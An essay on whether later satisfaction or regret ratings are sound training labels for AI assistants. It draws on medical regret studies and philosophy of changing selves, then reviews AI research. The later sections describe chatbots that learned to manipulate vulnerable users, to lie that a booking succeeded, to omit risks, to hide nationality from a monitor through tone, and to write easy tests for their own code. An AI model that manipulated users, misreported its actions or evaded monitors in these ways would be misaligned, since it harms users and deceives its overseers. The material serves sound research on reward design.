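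It also helps to ask people about regret at fixed times after treatment. Wallis and colleagues asked the same group of men after three years and after five, and 13% reported regret both times. Some earlier surveys had found more regret among patients treated longer ago, but they compared different people at a single time, so those patients may also have had older treatments or less information. A developer that surveys all its users on one day would have the same problem, because its earliest users also had its oldest model.

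The decision aid trials suggest reporting regret alongside what patients knew, how well their choices matched their values, and what happened to them. Low regret is much better evidence of good advice when people understood the risks they were taking than when they still don't know about them.

Other parts of the medical approach are harder to copy. A man chooses a treatment for prostate cancer once or a few times and is likely to remember it, while someone may ask an assistant dozens of small questions in a week. Even patients with brain tumours had trouble separating their regrets about different treatments, which correlated at 0.51 to 0.67. Users are unlikely to do better with 40 conversations. Wallis and colleagues could also check medical records to see which treatment each man had received and how advanced his cancer was. An AI developer often doesn't know whether the user followed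 the advice, let alone what else was happening in their life.

The biggest difference from medicine is that an assistant trained to lower regret scores would try thousands of small changes in what it says and keep the ones that work, which doctors don't usually do. It could learn to lower regret by changing what patients expect. Across the two groups of men who compared their side effects with what they had expected, about 14% had regrets. If unpleasant surprises cause the higher rate among the disappointed men, an assistant that exaggerated every side effect could reduce the overall rate to about 10% without improving anyone's health. It might also scare some men away from a treatment they needed. The developer couldn't detect the exaggeration from a regret survey, but could catch it by asking people what risks they expect before they decide and comparing their answers with the real figures.

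## Does a person's later self have authority over the earlier one?

A later self usually knows more about how a choice turned out, but this doesn't show that its values should count for more than the earlier self's. A customer who regrets buying a television because it can't play 8K films has only learned a fact, and he would have changed his mind in the shop if someone had told him. A man who becomes impotent after prostate surgery and later says that it isn't a problem may have changed what he cares about. Telling him beforehand that he would come to feel this way might not have affected his choice.

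We can try to tell such cases apart by imagining that the earlier self learns everything the later one knows. If the two would then agree, the later self is just better informed, and we have little reason to ignore it. If they would still disagree, we need some other reason to side with one of them.

### Ideals that fade

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit large estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

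The older man is thinking clearly, and he has had many more years to learn about land and peasants. Yet Parfit thinks the man's wife could plausibly believe that he can't release her from her promise, because she made it to someone who, in a sense, no longer exists. On Parfit's view, the connections between a person at different times are a matter of degree. If someone's character and ideals change enough, we can reasonably speak of an earlier and a later self.

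This way of thinking also weakens the young man's claim. If the older man is too different to cancel the promise, then the young man was giving away something close to another person's inheritance. Parfit says we ought to stop people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others.

A different case challenges the view that we should always give full weight to our future desires. From the age of 7 to 24, someone wants above all to be a poet, even if he later stops wanting it. He then loses this desire, though he thinks as highly of poetry as ever. Few people would say he now has a strong reason to write poems. But if he can ignore a past desire because he no longer has it, it is hard to see why he must give full weight to future desires he doesn't have yet.

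The problem is sharper when values change. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. To give both sets of values equal weight, he would have to take what he now finds contemptible as seriously as what he now finds worthwhile, which Parfit considers irrational. If the young man foresees a particular change of mind and believes it will make him wiser, he has in effect already changed his mind. But people don't always become wiser with age, and Parfit says that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.

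Later regret doesn't always reveal a mistake either. In another of his cases, someone borrows a large sum to help one group of people in great distress, and later meets a second group he would rather have helped. The borrower doesn't think the second group has a stronger claim, but he is more vividly aware of their suffering. He regrets the loan, though taking it was reasonable.

Someone who doesn't care today about next year's toothache still seems to have a reason to see a dentist. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer defends the moderate view that our future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now.

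### Being glad of a bad decision

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when we can infer that we should do something from the fact that we'll be glad we did. The inference seems fine when Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, but wrong when a fourteen-year-old reasons that if she has a baby now, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl should wait, even though her prediction is probably correct and her gladness would be reasonable.

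The inference appears to rest on something like the principle that if you will reasonably prefer something later, when you are no worse informed and no worse a judge, you should prefer it now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth doesn't change. But Harman argues that what it is reasonable to prefer changes, because we come to love particular people. The mother's love gives her a reason to be glad that her child exists, a reason she didn't have at fourteen.

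Harman argues that the girl shouldn't choose by comparing how glad she would be of each option, even if she would be glad either way because she would also love a child she had at twenty-five. Harman's example is Mary, who has four children and only just makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. Yet if she had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, while if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been sensible. An assistant trained on how glad people are would therefore advise Mary to have the fifth child.

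Harman makes the same argument about parents who decline a cochlear implant for a deaf baby. That case is more controversial because she assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, which some deaf advocates reject.

Harman argues that expecting to be glad about a choice is evidence that the choice is right, but that other facts can defeat this evidence. The evidence is good when the same thing makes the choice better and makes us glad, as with finishing the paper. It is poor when the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading information, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person we would otherwise have become. Suppose the woman who took a job abroad met her husband there. Twenty years later, her gladness that she went may mostly reflect her love for him, which would be little help to someone else deciding whether to take a job abroad.

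In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argues that unconditional love for a child commits a mother to affirming what had to happen for the child to exist, including her own decision to conceive. She can't sincerely wish, all things considered, that she had decided otherwise, but this doesn't justify the decision. Wallace thinks the same reasoning can apply to whole lives. If people's most valued projects depend on unjust social arrangements, affirming their lives may commit them to affirming those arrangements too. If attachment can prevent regret in this way, the fact that someone can't regret a decision is weak evidence that it was right.

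### Choices that change who judges them

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether we can foresee what we are choosing. She imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it is wonderful but that you can't understand what it is like while you are still human. Becoming a vampire would teach you something you can't learn any other way, and would also change what you care about. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this.

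Asking people who have had an experience seems sensible when the experience leaves their tastes much the same. A stranger's report, for example, predicted students' enjoyment of a speed date better than the students' own forecasts did. Becoming a vampire changes your tastes, so your friends' reports are evidence that you would be content as a vampire, but much weaker evidence that the life is good by your current standards. Paul suggests deciding instead whether you want to discover what the new life, and your new preferences, would be like. That choice depends on what you care about now, including how much you value the discovery.

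The problem is worse when someone else influences the choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, which steers people without forcing them, should leave them better off by their own judgment. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses an objection by Paul and Sunstein: if a nudge leads to a transformative experience, people may approve of it afterwards only because it changed their values. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) argues that similar limits apply to justifying a decision made for someone else by saying they will be glad of it. An assistant trained on later approval raises the same worry if its advice can change what people value.

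### Which comparison matters

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and prefer being married if they don't. If we should never do what our later self will wish we hadn't done, both choices are wrong. Bykvist argues that how we would have felt about a life we never led is irrelevant to what is prudent. This suggests that we should compare how well each life would suit the person living it, and ignore what that person would think of the other life.

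Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the difference with two menus:

| Menu | What the pill does | Dessert |
|---|---|---|
| Pill A | Makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more | Lemon sorbet |
| Pill B | Makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less | Dark chocolate ice cream |

Suppose you must choose between a menu with sorbet and a menu with ice cream, and your choice will affect your tastes. If you choose the sorbet menu, you will love sorbet but love ice cream even more. If you choose the ice cream menu, you will hate ice cream but hate sorbet even more. The sorbet menu is clearly better, because you will love what you eat. But Harman considers, and leaves open, a rule that tells us to do something if we'll be glad we did it and would regret not doing it. If taste is all that matters, this rule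 recommends the ice cream menu, because you will prefer ice cream to sorbet whichever menu you choose.

The example matters for how developers word surveys. The question "Would you rather have had the other dessert?" favours pill B, while "How much did you like your dessert?" favours pill A. The second kind of question is better for comparing groups, though response shift may mean that a 9 from one group isn't the same as a 9 from the other.

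### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew doesn't let the later self decide alone. He compares a person to a company that includes all their past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. If $U_i(a)$ is how much the self at time $i$ would value the result of option $a$, if the person chose it, the option's overall value is

$$U(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(a),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. When the result is uncertain, the person averages over the possibilities using their present beliefs.

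In one of his examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. In one way that things could go, being her parent is worth 2 to them now, 6 in five years and 2 in ten years. If each self has a weight of one-third, this outcome is worth

$$\frac{2 + 6 + 2}{3} = \frac{10}{3} \approx 3.3,$$

compared with 1 for not adopting.

The weights are more important when selves disagree. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She already values conformity a little more than self-direction, but she would still find police work frustrating now. The job would probably lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her today. Suppose police work is worth 2 to her now and 9 to the officer she would become, while conservation is worth 8 at both times (the numbers are made up).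 Late ratings favour the police, by 9 to 8. If the later self has weight $w$ and the present self has the rest, police work is worth

$$2(1-w) + 9w = 2 + 7w,$$

which is more than 8 only if $w$ is above 6/7, or about 86%. With equal weights, conservation wins by 8 to 5.5.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that share more with the present one, such as memories, beliefs and values. A past self may also deserve weight if the present self benefits from its sacrifices. On this view, the more a choice changes someone, the less their later approval counts. A rating after twenty years could therefore deserve less weight than one after a year, even though the person has learned more by then.

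This seems right for Aneri if she doesn't want to value conformity more than she does now. It seems less clearly right for Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, who takes everything seriously but would like to value frivolity a little more. If he spends more time with a light-hearted friend and comes to share some of her values, he will have changed in a way he wanted. That seems to give his later opinion a claim to authority that Aneri's would lack.

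### Judging a plan when it is over

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Michael Bratman gives the later self a more limited role. He asks when it is rational to stick to a plan you are tempted to abandon. His no-regret condition favours sticking to the plan if, at its end, you would be glad you had and would regret it if you hadn't.

The condition fits the office workers who planned to eat fruit and then wanted a chocolate bar. Their plan conflicts with what they want when tempted, and how they will feel afterwards can settle which to follow. But the condition doesn't support sticking to every plan. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before you have to decide whether to drink. Drinking the toxin would then gain you nothing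 and you would regret it, so the condition gives you no reason to drink it.

Bratman's idea depends on people caring, while they are acting, about how they will see their decision at the end of the plan, so it doesn't give authority to every later self. It supports surveying people about a diet or a course of study once they have finished it. It is harder to apply to having a child or moving abroad, which have no obvious end and may change what people care about.

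### When the later self understands less

In an advance directive, people say what medical treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. With dementia, the later self usually understands less than the earlier one, so we can't defend the later self's authority by saying that it is better informed.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagines that, while she was well, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

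Dworkin argues that Margo's earlier decision still has authority. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or being free of pain, from critical interests, which depend on a person's convictions about what makes their life as a whole good. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thinks she can no longer form new convictions of this kind. He concludes that her old ones still count, much as a dead person's wishes can.

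Rebecca Dresser disagrees in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that we should give priority to the patient's present interests, and Margo enjoys her life. Dresser also doubts that healthy people know enough about life with dementia to make such a decision well, and notes that many people care less than Dworkin supposes about the overall shape of their lives.

Dresser's point about knowledge makes the case less one-sided. Margo now understands less about almost everything, but she knows what her days are like, which the woman who signed the document could only imagine. Dresser also thinks Margo's present well-being matters whether or not Margo can evaluate her life, so her argument doesn't require Margo to be the better judge. If Margo said she was happy, both philosophers could believe her and still disagree about the antibiotics.

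### An adviser who knows everything

Perhaps we should give authority to whichever self is best informed, whether earlier or later. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposes that what is good for a person is, roughly, what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. His *Moral Realism*, from the same year, describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

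This adviser differs from a later self in two ways. He knows what every available drink would do, whereas Lonnie the next morning knows only what the milk did. He also considers what would be good for Lonnie as he is, including his thirst, whereas people looking back often judge by what suits them now.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be such an adviser. To compare possible lives properly, the adviser may have to know what each is like to live. If he lives them one after another, his memories of earlier lives will affect how he experiences later ones. For example, he can't learn what it is like to have never left a small village if he remembers living in Paris. He could forget each life before starting the next, but he would then have to recover all those memories and compare the lives fairly from a single point of view, and it isn't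 clear that he could.

Connie Rosati raises a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Your character affects what you can appreciate, so there may be no single character that would let you appreciate every life. Even if there were, someone with that character might be so unlike you that you would have no reason to accept their preferences as a guide to your own good.

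These objections apply more strongly to a real later self. The woman who went abroad has lived one of her possible lives and can only imagine the other. The life she lived also helped to form the character she judges with. Reports from people who stayed at home would help, but their lives have shaped them too. Combining the two sets of reports gives a developer information about both paths, but none from anyone who has lived both.

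### What a hindsight label would need

A hindsight label can be useful evidence even if the later self has no authority over the earlier one. If people's values have stayed much the same and they have learned something relevant, their later judgment can show what they would have wanted had they known it earlier. That is enough to justify a lower rating for the false claim about 8K resolution.

Where values have changed, the person should at least have accepted, before choosing, that the new values would be a better guide. Giang would probably accept this, but Aneri might not. A developer could find out by having an assistant ask. For example, it could ask someone considering a job in banking whether they would trust their own opinion if they came to care more about money. The assistant should ask before giving its advice, because the advice might influence the answer. The later approval also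 shouldn't come mainly from attachments that the choice created, or from getting used to limited options.

On some views, no label could meet this standard in the hardest cases. If only present desires can give us reasons, later approval has no authority of its own, although a person who cares about their future will want to know about it. Parfit's argument about values implies the same for someone who expects to hold values they now think worthless. Paul's argument implies that approval after a transformative experience can't show that the choice was right by the person's earlier standards. Pettigrew gives the later self some say, but he would also include the values of other selves, which a late rating leaves out.

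These disagreements matter less if the assistant reports what later selves think and leaves the decision to the person asking. It could tell the woman considering a job abroad that most people who went were glad five years later, and that many of them had come to care less about living near their families. She can then decide whether she wants to become someone who feels that way. Training an assistant only to maximise late approval would not reward it for mentioning the second fact, and might reward the omission.

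## Can later satisfaction come from adaptation or influence instead of benefit?

People may be satisfied with a bad result because they have got used to it, because they expected something worse, or because someone has changed what they want. A late survey would then record the same high rating as if the advice had helped. Training makes the problem worse, because an assistant rewarded for high late ratings can learn to produce satisfaction in any of these ways.

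### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable against theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, a fox that doesn't want the grapes loses nothing by being unable to reach them. Elster argued that such adaptive preferences aren't autonomous, because the lack of options produces them without the person noticing. He had a higher opinion of people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended.

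Amartya Sen, an economist, and Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher, were more concerned with severe deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen describes a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although Sen considered widows an especially deprived group. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They hadn't protested until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, after which they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from health workers.

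The village would probably have scored higher on a satisfaction survey before the programme than after it. Similarly, an assistant that tells people about options they didn't know they had may help them and get lower ratings for it.

### When adjusting is reasonable

A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted, and she seems better off for it. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) notes that few writers would ignore adaptive preferences altogether. Donald Bruckner goes further in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), arguing that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

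Serene Khader wants to help people whose preferences harm them, but she warns against assuming that they can't judge for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may be making the best bargain open to her because she depends on his income, not because she believes she deserves less. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls her approach "deliberative perfectionist". On this approach, public institutions should intervene, but they should work with the people concerned to decide what would help, guided by a general idea of what a good life requires.

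Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling harmful adaptation from reasonable adjustment. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn, 2011) proposes one based on whether an influence works only while the person is unaware of it.

| Proposed by | Test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Would the preference reverse if the person had other options? | People can't easily say what they would want in a different situation |
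| Colburn | Would the preference survive if the person knew what had caused it? | Causes are hard to establish |
| Bruckner | Does the person endorse the preference when they think about it? | Adaptation may have shaped that opinion too |
| Khader | Is the preference bad for the person's basic flourishing, did it form in bad conditions, and would they probably give it up in better ones? | Someone has to decide what flourishing requires |

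Bruckner's test is the easiest to turn into a survey question, though someone who has adapted thoroughly may pass it. A developer can sometimes run Elster's test as an experiment, though not on choices that can't be undone, such as spending ten years in the wrong career. Suppose the customer whose television lacks 8K says he is content. The shop could offer a random sample of such customers a free exchange for a set of the same price that plays 8K films. If most of them accept eagerly, their contentment was a poor sign that the first set suited them.

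### Dialysis patients' moods

Researchers can study illness to test whether people who say they have adapted really feel better. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39 for life on dialysis. The patients may have said they felt better than they did, or the healthy people may have misjudged the illness.

*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 hemodialysis patients, who needed about three hours of treatment three times a week, with 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day. At each beep, they rated how they had been feeling just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The estimates of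 a typical week come from the World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings*.

| Average mood (−2 to 2) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate of a typical week, given beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Reports during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The patients' estimates were close to their reports during the week, which is evidence against the idea that they were putting on a brave face. Their mood was also only slightly lower than that of healthy people. The difference was 0.13 and could be due to chance, with a rough 95% interval from 0.06 higher to 0.32 lower for the patients. However, only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and response shift could be hiding a real difference in mood.

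Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis underestimated how well patients adapt. According to The Psychologist, the patients also misjudged the effect of illness on their mood. They predicted that they would feel much better if they had never been ill, but the healthy group's reports suggest a small difference at most.

People care about more than their mood, so these results don't show that losing one's kidneys does little harm. The patients still had to follow a strict diet and spend about nine hours a week attached to a dialysis machine. They can sincerely report being happy and still have good reason to want their health back.

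### Whose rating should be the label?

A colostomy is an operation that brings the bowel out through the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (*Misremembering colostomies*, 2006) surveyed 195 patients, including 100 whose colostomy had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. They measured how much people valued life with a colostomy by asking how many years of life they would give up for better health. For example, someone who thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth eight in full health gives it a value of 0.8.

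Former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower value than current patients did. Both groups had lived with one, so we can't choose between their ratings just by trusting whoever has the relevant experience. Former patients may be the better judges because they have lived both with and without a colostomy, but they may also have forgotten how well they coped, a possibility raised in the paper's title.

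Former patients may also have had a worse time with their colostomies. In *Happily hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months, starting a week after surgery, and found that they adapted to permanent colostomies but not to temporary ones. Former patients had temporary colostomies by definition, so their low ratings may accurately describe months of waiting for a reversal, and would then be a poor guide for someone facing a permanent colostomy. The finding also fits Gilbert and Ebert's result that people grow fonder of a choice they can't reverse.

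*It must be awful for them* suggests that patients and healthy people may both be answering sensibly from different starting points. A healthy person sees a colostomy as a loss, while a patient already lives with one. Pain seems to be an exception to the usual pattern. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005), people in pain gave pain lower ratings than people without it did.

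The choice of rater can therefore change which treatment the labels favour. Suppose treatment A leaves a disability that at first lowers patients' satisfaction by 4 points, but 90% of that drop disappears as they adapt. Treatment B leaves a pain that lowers satisfaction by 1 point and never fades. Early labels favour B, but late labels favour A, because the disability then lowers satisfaction by only 0.4 points. The late labels are right if patients care only about how they will feel. But if they would still give up years of life to be rid of the disability, a satisfaction survey leaves out something important.

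It seems best to choose raters according to the question being asked. People who currently live with a permanent colostomy are the best source on what daily life with one is like. The patient who has to decide should judge how much that life is worth compared with the alternatives, after hearing from both current and former patients. A single satisfaction score used as a training label can't distinguish between these two judgments.

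### Better ratings for worse results

An assistant trained on hindsight labels can raise them by improving outcomes, by lowering expectations or by changing what the user wants. Lowering expectations may be the easiest. Suppose satisfaction is the outcome minus what the person expected:

| | Outcome | Expectation | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result after high hopes | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Worse result after low hopes | 5 | 3 | +2 |

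Training on these labels would favour the advice that left the person 2 points worse off. This example is extreme, because people also care about the outcome itself. If satisfaction is

$$O + k(O - E),$$

where $O$ is the outcome, $E$ the expectation and $k$ the weight on surprise, then the better result scores $7 - k$ and the worse one $5 + 2k$. The worse result wins only if $k$ is more than 2/3. Wallis and colleagues' finding that men whose side effects were much worse than expected had far more regret suggests that surprise matters, but it doesn't tell us $k$.

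Immediate ratings reward high expectations instead, so in this simple model a developer could use one error to cancel the other. If the rating on the day equals $E$, then adding $k$ times that rating to the late one gives

$$O + k(O - E) + kE = (1 + k)\,O,$$

which depends only on the outcome. Real ratings won't cancel so neatly, and the developer would have to estimate $k$. But the calculation is a reason to keep the early ratings after collecting late ones. An assistant that corrects an unrealistic hope should also not lose reward for doing so, which is another advantage of scoring the outcome separately from the surprise.

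### Recommenders that change their users

Well before chatbots were popular, researchers were studying how a system can change the people who evaluate it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever was easiest to enjoy given what the recommender showed them. Some tastes made users more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

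The researchers compared a recommender that considered only the next choice with one trained to maximise engagement over ten choices. They scored the recommended items by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The researchers treated random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Next choice only | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
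|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best by the tastes it had helped to create and worst by the users' original tastes. If surveyed, these users would have said they were pleased. The penalty in the last column favors items that also score well by the other two standards. It reduced engagement by about 30% and largely prevented the shift in tastes.

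This method requires a company to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to make this prediction from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. A recommender trained using that model did nearly as well as one trained with full knowledge of how tastes changed. But they had designed the simulation to reward changing users' tastes. The method also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and its penalty discourages good changes too, such as a growing interest in a subject the user would never have found alone.

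### Letting the final self judge everything

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should try to satisfy. They write $R_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ for how good action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ is according to someone in state of mind $\theta$. One answer is to let the person's final state of mind, $\theta_H$, judge everything that happened:

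$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t).$$

This is close to what a hindsight label measures. It is appealing because people's views often improve as they learn, but the formula places no limit on how the system can change the person who makes the final judgment.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three days of conspiracy theories score as follows:

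| Who judges | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Influencing Bob is rewarded only after the first couple of days if his daily judgments are used, but from the first day if his final judgment is used. Liang and colleagues avoid this case in their argument for hindsight by assuming that the customer's preferences don't change.

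Letting the original Bob judge fixes this example, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Judging by the preferences people would have developed without the system, as the penalty for recommenders does, prevents the system from helping anyone improve on those preferences and can still lead to unwanted influence.

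Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. The most cautious allows the system to influence people only if every state of mind they could end up in would rate the results at least as highly as having no system at all. If $\pi$ is the system's behaviour and $\pi_0$ is doing nothing, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

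This rule protects Bob only by forbidding the system to do anything. It could also stop an assistant from encouraging someone to study philosophy if one possible later self would resent it.

Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't reliably help. Looking further ahead gives it more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from that influence. But it can also reveal harms that a shorter view misses, such as the loss of trust after people click on clickbait. A developer who waits longer before asking for a rating faces a similar trade-off.

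### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which safety training had made mostly harmless, and repeatedly retrained it on its latest ratings. It soon learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or act violently and who would reward encouragement.

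In one version, only 2% of the simulated users gave such ratings. The chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background, gave them harmful encouragement, and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who looked at average ratings would have seen an improvement. Most standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also found little wrong.

Late ratings would have prevented some of this behaviour. In a booking task, the chatbot learned to say that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, which a traveller would discover at the airport at the latest. But when the researchers removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead. Late ratings could miss this, because someone who stays at home after a remark about the weather in New York won't find out that they would have enjoyed the trip.

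Another task gave the chatbot a crude kind of hindsight label. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows the danger of asking for a rating after a choice's first pleasant effects and before its harmful ones.

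These users were all simulated, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether a longer view makes manipulation worse. Adding safety examples did little to help, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 flattered users in general, so it is better evidence that training on user feedback is risky than that models learn to target a few people. The Claude users who kept false beliefs and approved of the conversations are closer to the kind of case that later ratings would miss.

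### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

If results can mislead an evaluator, a developer might reward an answer before anyone sees its results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, January 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes doing this to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in an unwanted way that takes at least two steps.

The television case could involve such a plan. On day 0, the assistant falsely claims that the set has 8K. On day 6, just before the survey, it persuades the customer that nobody can see the difference 8K makes. The false claim alone would lead to a bad survey rating, but with the reassurance the rating is good, so training on it rewards both steps.

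Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The reassurance on day 6 would add nothing to the reward for the false claim on day 0. An assistant can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

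Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings. In one, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

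With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's as needing "careful consideration", then made its decision accordingly. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions. In a programming task, ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests for its own code. MONA led to better code, although the measured scores were lower.

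The researchers then replaced the forecast in the loan task with a simulated result. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten application, and the researchers used the quality of that decision as the approval score. Nationality began to influence decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback, and they cite Liang and colleagues' method as an example of such feedback.

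The comparison is only partly fair. Liang and colleagues don't show the conversation to the model that simulates outcomes, so the assistant can't change an outcome by rewording an answer. However, the simulated customer who gives the rating has read the conversation, so the assistant's wording could still affect how the customer reacts to the outcome.

### Foresight or hindsight?

The two methods mainly address different problems. A false claim that pleases the customer immediately is a one-step hack, which Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent. MONA can even give the assistant a reason to mislead the overseer about what an action will achieve. Forecasts help with the television only if the overseer knows more than the customer did.

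| What the assistant does | Late rating | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that a television has 8K | Low, once the customer finds out | Low, if the overseer can check |
| Reassures a disappointed customer just before the survey | High | Low, if the overseer recognises the tactic |
| Predicts a worse result than is likely | High | Low, if the overseer knows the odds |
| Gives unusual advice that works | High | Low, unless the overseer can see why it would work |

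Judging in hindsight works better when nobody can predict the result well. People overestimate how much a house will add to their happiness and how miserable dialysis will make them, and an overseer may make the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method, MONA, would miss some brilliant strategies, such as a famous AlphaGo move that top players at first thought was a blunder. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

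Foresight has the advantage over hindsight when the assistant can influence the person who will give the rating, especially over many conversations. This applies more to a personal assistant than to a shop's chatbot, because someone who talks to the same assistant every day for three months gives it many chances to shape both their choices and their opinion of those choices.

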